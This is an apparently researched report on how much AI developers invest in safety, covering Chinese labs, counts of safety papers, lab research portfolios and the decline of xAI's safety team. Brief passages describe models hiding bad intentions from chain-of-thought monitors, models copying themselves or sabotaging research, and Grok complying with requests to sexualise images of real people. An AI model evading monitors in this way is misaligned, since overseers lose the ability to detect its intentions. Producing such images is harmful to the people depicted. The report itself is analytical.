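The institute's index leaves these three out, so no survey answers exist for them. Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 contains a short section on red-teaming. The company used Promptfoo, an open-source tool that automatically generates attacks on a model, and compared the results with those for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. One or two engineers could do this work in a few weeks, and it falls far short of the expert-led biological and cyber testing in the leading Western labs' reports.

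In its Hong Kong prospectus, MiniMax reported 385 employees at the end of September 2025 and about $180 million of research and development spending in the first nine months of that year. The company must have people moderating content, because most of its revenue comes from consumer products, including a companion app called Talkie. Both MiniMax and Z.ai discuss safety in their listing documents, since a Chinese AI company has to tell investors about the content and data rules it must obey. But neither appears to report a safety headcount or budget, and, as with Anthropic's prospectus, safety spending can't be separated from the research total.

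ByteDance is the hardest to assess. Its researchers published a long survey on making language models trustworthy in 2023, so it has employed people with relevant skills. TikTok, which ByteDance then wholly owned, claimed about 40,000 trust and safety workers in 2024, but most of them dealt with videos and comments. Counting them all would give ByteDance one of the largest safety workforces in the world, but how many worked on AI safety is unknown. Outsiders also test its models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) covers ByteDance's Doubao alongside Western systems.

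### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The Chinese terms for network security, data security, content security and AI safety all end in it. An *anquan* team might study deceptive models, protect servers from hackers or remove posts about a banned subject. The Chinese name of Z.ai's "Safety Center" could also be translated as "Security Center".

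Chinese specialists separate these fields when they need to. The preface to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance from CAICT, a state research institute, contrasts AI *anquan* with traditional network and data *anquan*. It describes AI risks as more varied and harder to test for, and the defences against them as still exploratory. But job titles and team names rarely make the distinction clear.

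Companies' own web pages also mix different meanings of safety. Alibaba's *Business integrity* page lists top marks for the security of its cloud service alongside Qwen's certification under the national standard for generative AI safety. Qwen's guard model sorts harmful text into nine categories, including "Politically Sensitive Topics", according to a copy of the model card in FriendliAI's *Qwen3Guard Gen 8B*. An engineer who improves that classifier may be making it better at catching both violent content and politically sensitive questions.

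This could make a headcount too high or too low. Some of Z.ai's ten engineers may spend much of their time on political content, which most foreign readers wouldn't count as safety. A search only for Western terms such as "alignment" would miss a security engineer who works on keeping AI agents under control.

Job advertisements raise the same problem. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, covers vacancies at these six companies. Its published table shows which companies were hiring in eight areas, including coding, robotics, voice and companion apps, but safety isn't one of them. The companies may still have had safety vacancies, because the table covers products and research fields that interested Wu, Denain and Ho, who don't report having looked for safety jobs. Even a proper count of vacancies would leave out existing staff.

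In the study, Chinese labs asked technical applicants for an average of 1.6 years of experience, while American labs asked for 5.5. Junior staff usually cost less, so a Chinese team probably has a smaller wage bill than an American team of the same size, and fewer people who have done such work before.

### Research outside the companies

Much of China's published work on frontier risks comes from state-backed laboratories and universities. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing such risks. The laboratory then tested Chinese and Western models, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba, for their ability to help with cyber and biological attacks, deceive people, copy themselves and do AI research unsupervised. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines", which mark unacceptable danger, but some crossed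 its lower "yellow lines". The Future of Life Institute looked for results of this kind in DeepSeek's and Alibaba's own reports and found none.

Universities work on alignment methods. Peking University's LLM Safety Alignment Center builds on research by Yang Yaodong's team, which developed Safe RLHF. Ordinary training from human feedback uses a single score for how good an answer is, so a very helpful answer can score well even if it is somewhat harmful. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness and harm separately, then makes the model as helpful as possible while keeping the harm score below a limit. Yi Zeng directs both the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a laboratory for "Safe AI and Superalignment". He is also on the panel that grades companies for the Future of Life Institute.

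Several of these bodies belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. It is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Adding up its members' staff would therefore count people who also work on many other things. There appears to be no public total for the members' spending on safety.

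Most Chinese developers release their weights, so outside laboratories can test the models without asking permission. DeepSeek also publishes checkpoints from partway through training, which help researchers study how a model's behaviour develops. This outside work doesn't count towards the companies' own safety resources, but it may reduce what they feel they need to do themselves. However, outside testers normally start after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights, and they can't see how a company uses its models internally.

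### The December 2024 commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, under an industry alliance that CAICT helps to run. The commitments' English title is now "Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework", since the Chinese word *anquan* covers both security and safety. In the July 2025 version, the first commitment is to name a leader responsible for AI security and safety and to "establish specialized teams" for risk assessment and governance. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as signatories.

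If these companies have kept this commitment, each has at least one dedicated team, though DeepSeek hasn't described any. The text sets no minimum for staff, compute or money, so two people could satisfy it, and a content-security team might too. Another clause calls for signatories to disclose their safety measures. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed the pledges as generic, and none of the three companies had published its own safety framework by June 2026.

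### Low investment or hidden investment

The gaps in this record could mean that Chinese developers invest little in safety, or that they invest in ways outsiders can't see. Recent visitors found some evidence for both explanations.

In May 2026, a group of American and British AI specialists spent nine days visiting DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and other companies. One of them described the trip in *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published in the newsletter China Chatbot. Technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and argued that a start-up so short of compute had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. Researchers at several labs said they concentrated on the practical problems of current models. The visitors met only a few people at each company, and those people's opinions don't show how much the companies spend on safety.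 The writer also warned that the hosts wanted to make a good impression, but the Moonshot technicians' remarks probably don't exaggerate their commitment to safety research.

The same trip also revealed safety work that the labs hadn't advertised. A developer who trained AI agents for one company said the main challenge was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing partly on work by METR, an American research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Technicians had been working on such problems for months before China's internet regulator issued its guidance on agents.

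For alignment and interpretability, low investment is the more likely explanation. Chinese labs publish many of their training methods, and one Moonshot researcher told the visitors that without open source "no-one knows who we are". A company with that attitude would have little reason to hide thirty interpretability researchers. Yet the Future of Life Institute's count of papers relevant to extreme risks, up to May 2026, includes four from Alibaba and none from DeepSeek or Z.ai, compared with 46 from Anthropic and 28 from OpenAI. The count leaves out model cards and may miss work in Chinese, but these gaps probably don't explain so large a difference. xAI and Mistral also have no papers on the list, so the pattern is not unique to China.

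Safeguards and content security are different, because a Chinese company needs both to run a public chatbot legally but gains little by describing them. DeepSeek explained its filter in detail only when it submitted R1 to a journal. Dangerous-capability testing probably falls in between, because a developer may not want to announce that its model is good at hacking. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 suggests that some testing happens in private.

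The smaller standalone labs could hardly have large safety teams with so few employees. If 3.4% of MiniMax's staff worked on safety, the share Glass.ai found at the four Western labs, that would be 13 people.

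## What kinds of safety work does each developer pay for?

Two safety teams of the same size can work on very different problems. Anthropic is best known for alignment and interpretability research. Meta mostly describes security and testing for dangerous capabilities, while the Chinese developers mostly describe protecting their products from misuse. No developer is known to have published a breakdown of its safety staff or budget by kind of work, so outsiders have to infer the mix from papers, team lists and safety frameworks. These sources make research look like a larger share of safety work than it is, because researchers publish their results and the staff who ban scammers' accounts usually don't.

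The table uses the four kinds of work defined at the start. It shows what outsiders can see, which may differ from how each developer spends its money.

| Developer | Most visible safety work | Other work it has described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment and interpretability | Frontier red team, safeguards |
| OpenAI | Alignment, especially monitoring models' reasoning, and dangerous-capability evaluation | Interpretability, mental-health tests, reports on misuse |
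| Google DeepMind | Alignment and interpretability, on many topics | Dangerous-capability evaluation, account bans, watermarks |
| Meta | Dangerous-capability evaluation and security | An alignment team |
| xAI | Some dangerous-capability evaluation | A risk management framework |
| Mistral | Very little | Very little |
| Alibaba | Safeguards | A few research papers, content security |
| Z.ai | Safeguards | Monitoring of models in internal use |
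| DeepSeek | Safeguards | Safety benchmarks for R1 |
| Moonshot | Automated red-teaming | Very little |
| MiniMax | Very little, though it must moderate content | Very little |
| ByteDance | Research on trustworthy models | Content moderation, mostly for videos |

### The number of safety papers

The Future of Life Institute counts each company's publications on technical safety research relevant to extreme risks. Its 2026 counts cover only January to May.

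| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zach Stein-Perlman compiled the original list, up to July 2025, for AI Lab Watch, his project to evaluate AI companies' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute extended it to 31 May 2026 and added xAI, Mistral and the three Chinese companies. Work qualifies if it could plausibly help to avert large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. This includes interpretability, scalable oversight, dangerous-capability evaluations and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model). It also includes "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour.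 Tools, code and data count too, though companies nearly always release them with a paper. The list excludes research on capabilities, papers about hallucinations, and model cards (companies' descriptions of a new model and its test results).

Anthropic's lead in publications is recent. Across 2023 and 2024, Google DeepMind had 24, Anthropic 18 and OpenAI 14. In 2025 Anthropic had 20, more than the other two combined. If each company kept up its early 2026 pace all year, Anthropic would finish with about 19, Google DeepMind with 17 and OpenAI with 12, so the gap would narrow again. With numbers this small, a few delayed papers could change the comparison, and the 2025 change in who compiled the data may also have affected the counts.

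The order is the same in a separate list, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which includes 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta. The two lists nearly match on Anthropic for 2025, but the Future of Life Institute lists only one Meta publication from that year. The total for a company with so few papers depends heavily on what the compiler considers relevant.

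### Safety as a share of published research

Companies that publish more research tend to publish more safety research too, so the number of safety papers a company publishes is a poor measure of its priorities. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* instead estimates the share of each company's research that is about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. He gave the titles to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, which estimated how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then sorted the titles into safety and non-safety and fitted a curve to each company's results over time.

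The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. The three companies' margins of error overlapped or nearly did, so the companies can't be ranked with confidence. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023.

The number of Anthropic's safety publications nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Their share of the company's output could still have fallen if its other output grew faster, and Finke suggested that teams such as the one behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may have begun to publish more. A reader also pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program hadn't searched, and he agreed that the analysis needed a second version. The falling share is therefore weak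 evidence that Anthropic moved effort away from safety.

Google DeepMind shows the opposite pattern, publishing fewer safety papers each year even as they make up a slightly larger share of its papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that AI developers and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. This may explain the rising share, because when a company's total output shrinks faster than its safety output, the safety share rises without any increase in safety work.

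The companies' totals also cover very different kinds of work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* credits Google and DeepMind together with 969 papers on generative AI, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of work on scientific problems, which has little to do with Gemini. Another of Finke's readers noted that the labs keep most of their research on improving language models secret. What matters is the fraction of work on frontier language models that goes to safety, which can't be calculated from blog titles.

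### What the papers are about

The best source on the topics of this research is older. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assigns each of 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to a single topic. The papers date from January 2022 to July 2024, and each either appeared on a company's website or had a first author who worked there. The last column below matches the topics to the nearest of the four kinds of safety work.

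| Topic | Papers | Kind of safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Training models on human feedback | 31 | Alignment and interpretability |
| Interpretability | 19 | Alignment and interpretability |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Safeguards |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
| Power-seeking by models | 3 | Alignment and interpretability |
| Honesty of models | 3 | Alignment and interpretability |
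| Safer alternatives to today's way of building AI | 2 | Alignment and interpretability |
| Unlearning | 2 | Safeguards |
| Model organisms | 1 | Alignment and interpretability |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Alignment and interpretability |
| AI control | 0 | Alignment and interpretability |

Alignment and interpretability account for 59 of the 80 papers (74%) in the study by Delaney and colleagues. Work closest to safeguards makes up 15%, and evaluations 11%. The study excluded security and work on models already in use.

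Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues give the total as 17 in their text and 19 in their table, perhaps because they had corrected an earlier version that left out some papers. Anthropic's share is more than 60% either way.

All of these methods have flaws, and none gives a reliable figure for the share of a company's research that goes to safety, but two findings look solid. The three leading Western labs produce most of the published safety research, including 114 of the 127 works on the Future of Life Institute's list. Anthropic also specialises in interpretability more than its rivals do.

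### How the three leading labs differ

Anthropic's research agenda includes interpretability, scalable oversight, how models generalise from their training, and tests for dangerous failures. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described interpretability as a race against rapidly advancing AI and wanted tools by 2027 that could "reliably detect most model problems". Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, has proposed continuous testing with several overlapping safety mechanisms, so that one can catch what another misses.

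The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection. Researchers might use an interpretability tool to discover that a model is deceptive and still have no way to make it honest. The criticism applies more to Anthropic's research than to its products, since the company also builds "constitutional classifiers", filters trained on written rules to block dangerous requests and answers.

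OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Six concern alignment or interpretability, and the other two are Preparedness and dangerous-capability evaluations. The institute's reviewers gave OpenAI the top score for risk assessment, partly because it runs a broader set of tests than its rivals.

OpenAI's most distinctive research is on monitoring models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. The method works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. If training penalises suspicious thoughts, a model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. OpenAI therefore tries to avoid grading the chain of thought during training. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it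 had accidentally graded the chain of thought to a limited extent while training some released models. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor.

OpenAI also works on automating alignment research with AI models. Delaney and colleagues describe how its Superalignment team had GPT-4 explain what individual neurons do in GPT-2, a much smaller model. More recently, OpenAI's researchers have trained agents to report their own misbehaviour and looked for unknown kinds of misalignment in real-world use. Yet Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at the company in 2025, and no named successor to Superalignment. OpenAI publishes general safety principles but doesn't say in them how it divides its effort.

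Google DeepMind set out a more detailed research plan in its April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The paper divides the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. The company proposes to deal with misalignment by training models to have the right aims, and by limiting the damage if that fails. To decide whether to release a model, it would build a "safety case", a structured argument that the model either can't do serious harm or would be caught if it tried. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* also lists everyday protections at Google DeepMind, such as banning accounts and training models to refuse requests.

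In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It now favours methods that help with practical tasks, even if researchers understand the model only partly. Two labs that both fund interpretability may therefore be funding different kinds of research.

### Portfolios at the other developers

Meta gave outside evaluators access to versions of its Muse Spark model before release, and it pays people who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Meta has only nine papers on the Future of Life Institute's list, and the institute found no Meta programme to fund or mentor outside safety researchers. Meta's safety work appears to focus on checking its own models, with much less long-term research than at the three leading labs.

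xAI has published a risk management framework and some test results, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that it had no data on whether its models could do AI research. Mistral has no public strategy for extreme risks.

The Chinese developers concentrate on product safety, such as Alibaba's guard models and Z.ai's jailbreak prevention. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all described safeguards on their own services. Arb Research's claim that Chinese companies often don't attempt to be safe, even in the everyday sense of adding safeguards, is therefore too strong for these three. It fits downloaded models better, since they come without those safeguards.

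Grants to outside researchers are one of the few kinds of safety spending with published amounts. OpenAI has promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research that Britain's AI Security Institute created, and set aside $2 million for research on AI and mental health. Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, according to the Future of Life Institute, which appears to have taken the figure from a grants directory rather than from the company. Anthropic funds and mentors fellows for four months of work on topics such as oversight, interpretability and control. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable programme at xAI, Mistral or the Chinese companies it covers.

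### What publication counts miss

Labs mostly report their dangerous-capability evaluations in model cards, which the Future of Life Institute's list excludes. The count therefore omits much of the work for which the institute's reviewers rated OpenAI highest. It also omits almost all safeguards operations, because people who investigate misuse of ChatGPT or label harmful answers for Alibaba may never write a paper.

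Companies also have reasons to keep safety research secret. Delaney and colleagues think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, because a detailed account of a defence could help attackers get around it. Other research makes a model both safer and more capable, and a company may not want its rivals to have it. Interpretability research is safer to publish, so it probably makes up a larger share of published safety papers than of all safety work.

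Publication policies differ too. Finke thought OpenAI sets a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic does. He also wrote that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind found it harder to get resources or permission to publish. That account is second-hand, but it would fit Google DeepMind's falling number of safety papers.

Suppose one lab has 100 safety researchers, another has 30, and each researcher completes one project every two years. If the larger lab publishes a fifth of its projects and the smaller lab publishes all of them, the larger lab will publish 10 papers a year and the smaller lab 15. Counting papers would rank the two labs in the wrong order, even before considering each paper's importance. Counting citations instead can also change the order. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* ranks OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind by citations to safety and reliability research,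 although Google DeepMind has more papers on the other lists.

A literature search can miss a whole field of safety work. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the safety of interactions between AI systems, yet Google DeepMind has a team for game theory and multi-agent research. The search missed some of the team's relevant papers because their titles lacked the right keywords or their first authors worked elsewhere. The team doesn't describe its work as safety research, so a headcount of safety staff would probably miss it too.

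### Risk, usefulness or researchers' tastes

Usefulness to the product best explains which safety work nearly every developer pays for. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much more helpful, and it was the largest topic among the 80 papers that Delaney and colleagues sorted. Only three papers dealt with power-seeking, and research on it could limit the autonomy that makes AI agents valuable to customers. The Chinese developers' content filters also fit this explanation, because the filters are a condition of doing business.

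Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well. It was the second-largest topic, although its commercial benefits are indirect. Understanding models better might eventually help a company improve them, and impressive research attracts technical staff, but those incentives apply to all three labs. Delaney and colleagues suggested that interpretability research might instead be concentrated at Anthropic because of that company's values and history.

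Risk priorities seem to affect the timing of some work. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous even inside the company, because it might copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. OpenAI said it was therefore speeding up work on evaluations and safeguards for internal use. Work on AI control has also grown. None of the 80 papers up to July 2024 was mainly about it, but OpenAI now has a team or project for "safety oversight & control", and Anthropic's fellows can work on it. However, agents became important products over the same period, so a company interested only in sales would also have had reason to develop ways to control them.

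Risk can't fully explain why the leading labs fund different safety work, because their models pose similar dangers. Researchers' preferences probably matter most in long-term research, where a few people can set a team's direction. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said he would continue to work on AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic. But OpenAI still listed "Automating Alignment" among its projects in 2026. A company that wants AI to speed up its research in general has a commercial reason to keep such a project, whoever started it.

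## What happened to the safety team at xAI?

xAI had about four people working on safety in mid-2025, and by February 2026 the people who led that work had left. The company has since advertised safety jobs, but there is no public sign that it has rebuilt the team. The evidence includes a company survey answer, a lawsuit and remarks by people whom reporters didn't name, so the table separates them.

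| Period | Claim about safety staff | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Three safety engineers and one person on product safety | Company statement |
| Most of 2025 | An AI safety team of two or three people | Two anonymous sources |
| December 2025 | Three senior safety staff announced that they were leaving | Press report of the announcements |
| After September 2025 | "Most of the safety team left" | Allegation in a lawsuit by a named former employee |
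| February 2026 | The company had let the safety team go | One anonymous former employee |
| July 2026 | "No evidence of a meaningful safety team" | Outside assessment |

The two figures for 2025 are consistent. The lower one comes from *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. It covers the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. If the product safety worker wasn't part of that team, the company's answer leaves three people. The Post's sources said that similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Four people would be 0.4% of a workforce of 1,000, and xAI may have been larger.

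### The risk framework and Grok 4

In February 2025, xAI published a draft risk management framework and promised a final version within three months. It published the final version on 20 August, more than three months late. The final version sets numerical limits for models, including a lenient one that requires a model to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found some useful thresholds in xAI's framework, but said it gave nobody defined authority to act when a model crosses one.

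xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July, without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless" and asked what tests the company had run, Fortune (2025) reported. Marks works for a competitor, but outsiders had no published results with which to answer his question. xAI published Grok 4's model card on 20 August, the same day as the final framework and six weeks after the release. It may have run the tests earlier, but customers had to decide whether to use the model without seeing the results.

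The day before the release, Grok had praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted many of the posts and said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it, according to a second article in Fortune (2025).

Norman Mu led the safety team during this period. In a farewell message quoted in a self-published article on DEV Community, he credited the team with the company's first official risk framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. That is a lot of work for three or four people, which may partly explain why the framework and the Grok 4 model card came out late.

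### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, on 9 June 2026. He claims that co-founder Jimmy Ba fired him for raising safety concerns. His account in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) is the most detailed by a named insider, but it is his lawyers' argument and no court has tested it. Kim is seeking damages, partly for shares he lost when he was fired.

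Kim says that in December 2024, after xAI released an image generator, he first objected that safety had too few resources and too little support. He raised this with Ba, his supervisor, and with Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. In July 2025 he proposed stronger tests of whether Grok could help someone make a biological weapon, and training it to refuse dangerous questions. According to the complaint, Ba responded to such warnings by saying that "AI safety is useless".

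That month Kim moved to the safety team full-time, so the team may briefly have had one more member than xAI had reported. He helped collect data on catastrophic risks and studied political and racial bias in Grok with Hendrycks. The complaint attributes the "MechaHitler" posts to clumsy instructions meant to correct a perceived bias in the model, while xAI blamed bad code. Kim says that in August he sent the legal department a report on discrimination, and that he briefed Elon Musk on 12 September.

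Ba fired Kim three days later, the same week that Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their findings. According to the complaint, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected to the dismissal. Hendrycks later told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reasons.

The timing makes retaliation plausible, but xAI could have had other reasons to fire the engineer shortly before the presentation. Hendrycks, company emails and the written report could confirm or contradict much of the account. xAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the lawsuit. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a summary by the California employment firm BAM Law, lists no step after the June filing, and no later ruling is known.

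Kim describes Musk as expecting proper safety testing and Ba as the executive who ignored his instructions. The complaint alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that European law required, until Musk intervened. Other former employees blame Musk for the lack of safeguards.

### The wave of sexualised images

At the end of December 2025, users began flooding X with sexualised pictures of real people generated by Grok. Siddiqui and colleagues traced this to decisions xAI made over most of the year. Their account draws on internal documents and more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, many of them anonymous.

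xAI had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. In spring 2025 the company asked its human data team, which helps to train Grok, to sign a waiver accepting exposure to such material. By the summer it had relaxed the earlier rule. One person who worked on the image generator said that users had often asked Grok to "undress" people since the spring, and that it complied about 90% of the time.

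During the same months, Musk was pushing to make Grok more popular. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that in meetings he repeatedly promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to the chatbot. xAI also released flirtatious AI companions instructed to keep users emotionally engaged.

In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X, letting anyone with an account alter a photo. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

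The group estimated these totals by scaling up from a random sample, which contained 101 sexualised images of children, according to a press article in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). With 101 cases, the sampling error is roughly a fifth either way, which gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 images. How the group classified images matters more than this sampling error. It counted people in underwear or swimwear as well as those in sexual positions, and it had to judge from appearance who was a child.

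Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" made by Grok. His statement could be true even if the estimate is right, because an image didn't have to show nudity to be included in it. He also said that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that the company would immediately fix any fault that users exploited to get round this.

The company was slow to respond in public. Several days after Grok made a sexualised image of two young girls on 28 December, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official acknowledgement. A user had asked Grok to write the "apology" that was then circulating. xAI later limited image generation to paying accounts, and X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing wherever such images are illegal. The Post found that US users could still make such images in the Grok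 app after that. Authorities in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

### Departures and the "dead org"

Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving, Siddiqui and colleagues reported in the Post. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names them as Vincent Stark, Norman Mu and Alex Chen, and says none gave a reason. The DEV Community article dates their departures to February 2026, but the Post's date is more reliable. All three had therefore announced their exits before the flood of images began.

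Ba announced his own exit around 10 February, days after SpaceX had bought xAI. He had led the company's research and safety efforts, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). He thanked Musk publicly and did not mention a dispute over safety. If Kim's account of Ba is accurate, his exit removed an opponent of safety work, even though he was formally in charge of it.

*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), published in The Verge on 13 February, quotes an anonymous former employee who had left earlier that year as saying, "Safety is a dead org at xAI". He said that the company had let the safety team go and that little or no safety review remained, apart from basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. Another anonymous former employee said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk regarded safety measures as a form of censorship. This second employee said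 that engineers released changes straight to the public, for a long time without any human review.

These sources and the Post agree that xAI generally neglected safety, but they differ on some details. "Zero safety" can't be literally true if some filters remained. The Post describes senior staff announcing their departures, while Field's source describes the company dismissing a team, and both may have happened to different people. Neither of Field's sources had firsthand knowledge of how xAI worked after they left.

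Musk published a new organisation chart that month with four areas: the main Grok model and voice, coding, images and video, and a project to imitate whole companies with software. It shows no safety team. This is good evidence that xAI had no separate safety department, but weaker evidence that it had no safety staff at all, since a few safety engineers could still work inside one of the four areas.

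Several news articles repeated the quotations, including The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* and Futurism's *Safety Last*. They relied on the same two people, so they don't add independent support.

### Musk's case against a safety department

Musk replied that everyone's job at xAI is safety. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk dismissed separate safety teams as powerless and fake, and said they exist only to reassure outsiders. MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) reported that he also compared xAI with Tesla and SpaceX.

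This argument is partly reasonable, because a safety team that can't delay a release may achieve little. Kim's complaint describes a team in that position. Anthropic made a similar point when it objected to Glass.ai's headcount, but it also has dedicated teams whose published research outsiders can check. At xAI, the former employees describe engineers releasing changes that no second person had reviewed, which is hard to reconcile with safety being everyone's job.

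The comparison with rockets and cars is also weak. SpaceX has long had senior staff responsible for flight reliability, whatever their department is called. NASA examines the spacecraft that carry its astronauts, and American regulators can order a carmaker to recall a dangerous model. Grok went through no comparable government approval before its US release, so xAI's internal checks mattered more.

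### Changes since February 2026

After the image scandal, xAI tried to recruit more safety staff. Siddiqui and colleagues report that one advertised job involved building models to detect abuse, spam and threats to children, and another was for a manager to deal with law enforcement. Both jobs are safeguards or compliance work, closely related to the failure behind the scandal. Job advertisements don't show how many people the company hired.

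xAI also kept losing people. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported that Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, left in March. Kim had asked him about safety before joining the company. By the end of that month, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok have left since the SpaceX takeover. Most of them were probably not safety staff, and Musk has said he is rebuilding the company from the foundations. Still, the turnover means that new safety staff would have had few experienced colleagues to learn from.

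In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and urged it to build a substantial one. xAI had not answered that year's survey, so the finding doesn't prove that it had no team. But if xAI had rebuilt its team after a worldwide scandal, it would have had a strong reason to say so.

The lack of visible rebuilding is also relevant to Kim's account. If Ba had been the main obstacle to safety work, the team should have recovered after he left. xAI had nearly four months between his departure and the institute's cut-off for evidence, which was enough time to name a new head of safety if it wanted one. This makes it less likely that Ba alone was responsible.

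### Team size or product decisions

Product decisions explain most of the image wave. The safety team was about the same size for most of 2025, but the wave began only after xAI gave every X user access to its editing tools. If the image worker's 90% estimate is roughly right, Grok would already undress people in images months before the three safety leaders left. xAI had chosen to relax its rules on sexual material, while rivals with larger teams had restricted edits of real people.

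Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told the Post. More staff might have given more warnings, but nothing suggests that management would have acted on them. xAI and X announced restrictions within weeks of the scandal breaking, apparently without first rebuilding the safety team.

Staffing probably mattered more for the images of children. The company said it didn't want Grok to make illegal images, so it had failed to enforce its own policy. X normally found child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, which doesn't work for newly edited photos. Detecting those requires a different kind of filter, and people to build, test and monitor it. The job that xAI advertised afterwards included such work. Safety staff at X also struggled to find out which xAI team to contact.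 Making even one person clearly responsible could have reduced that problem.

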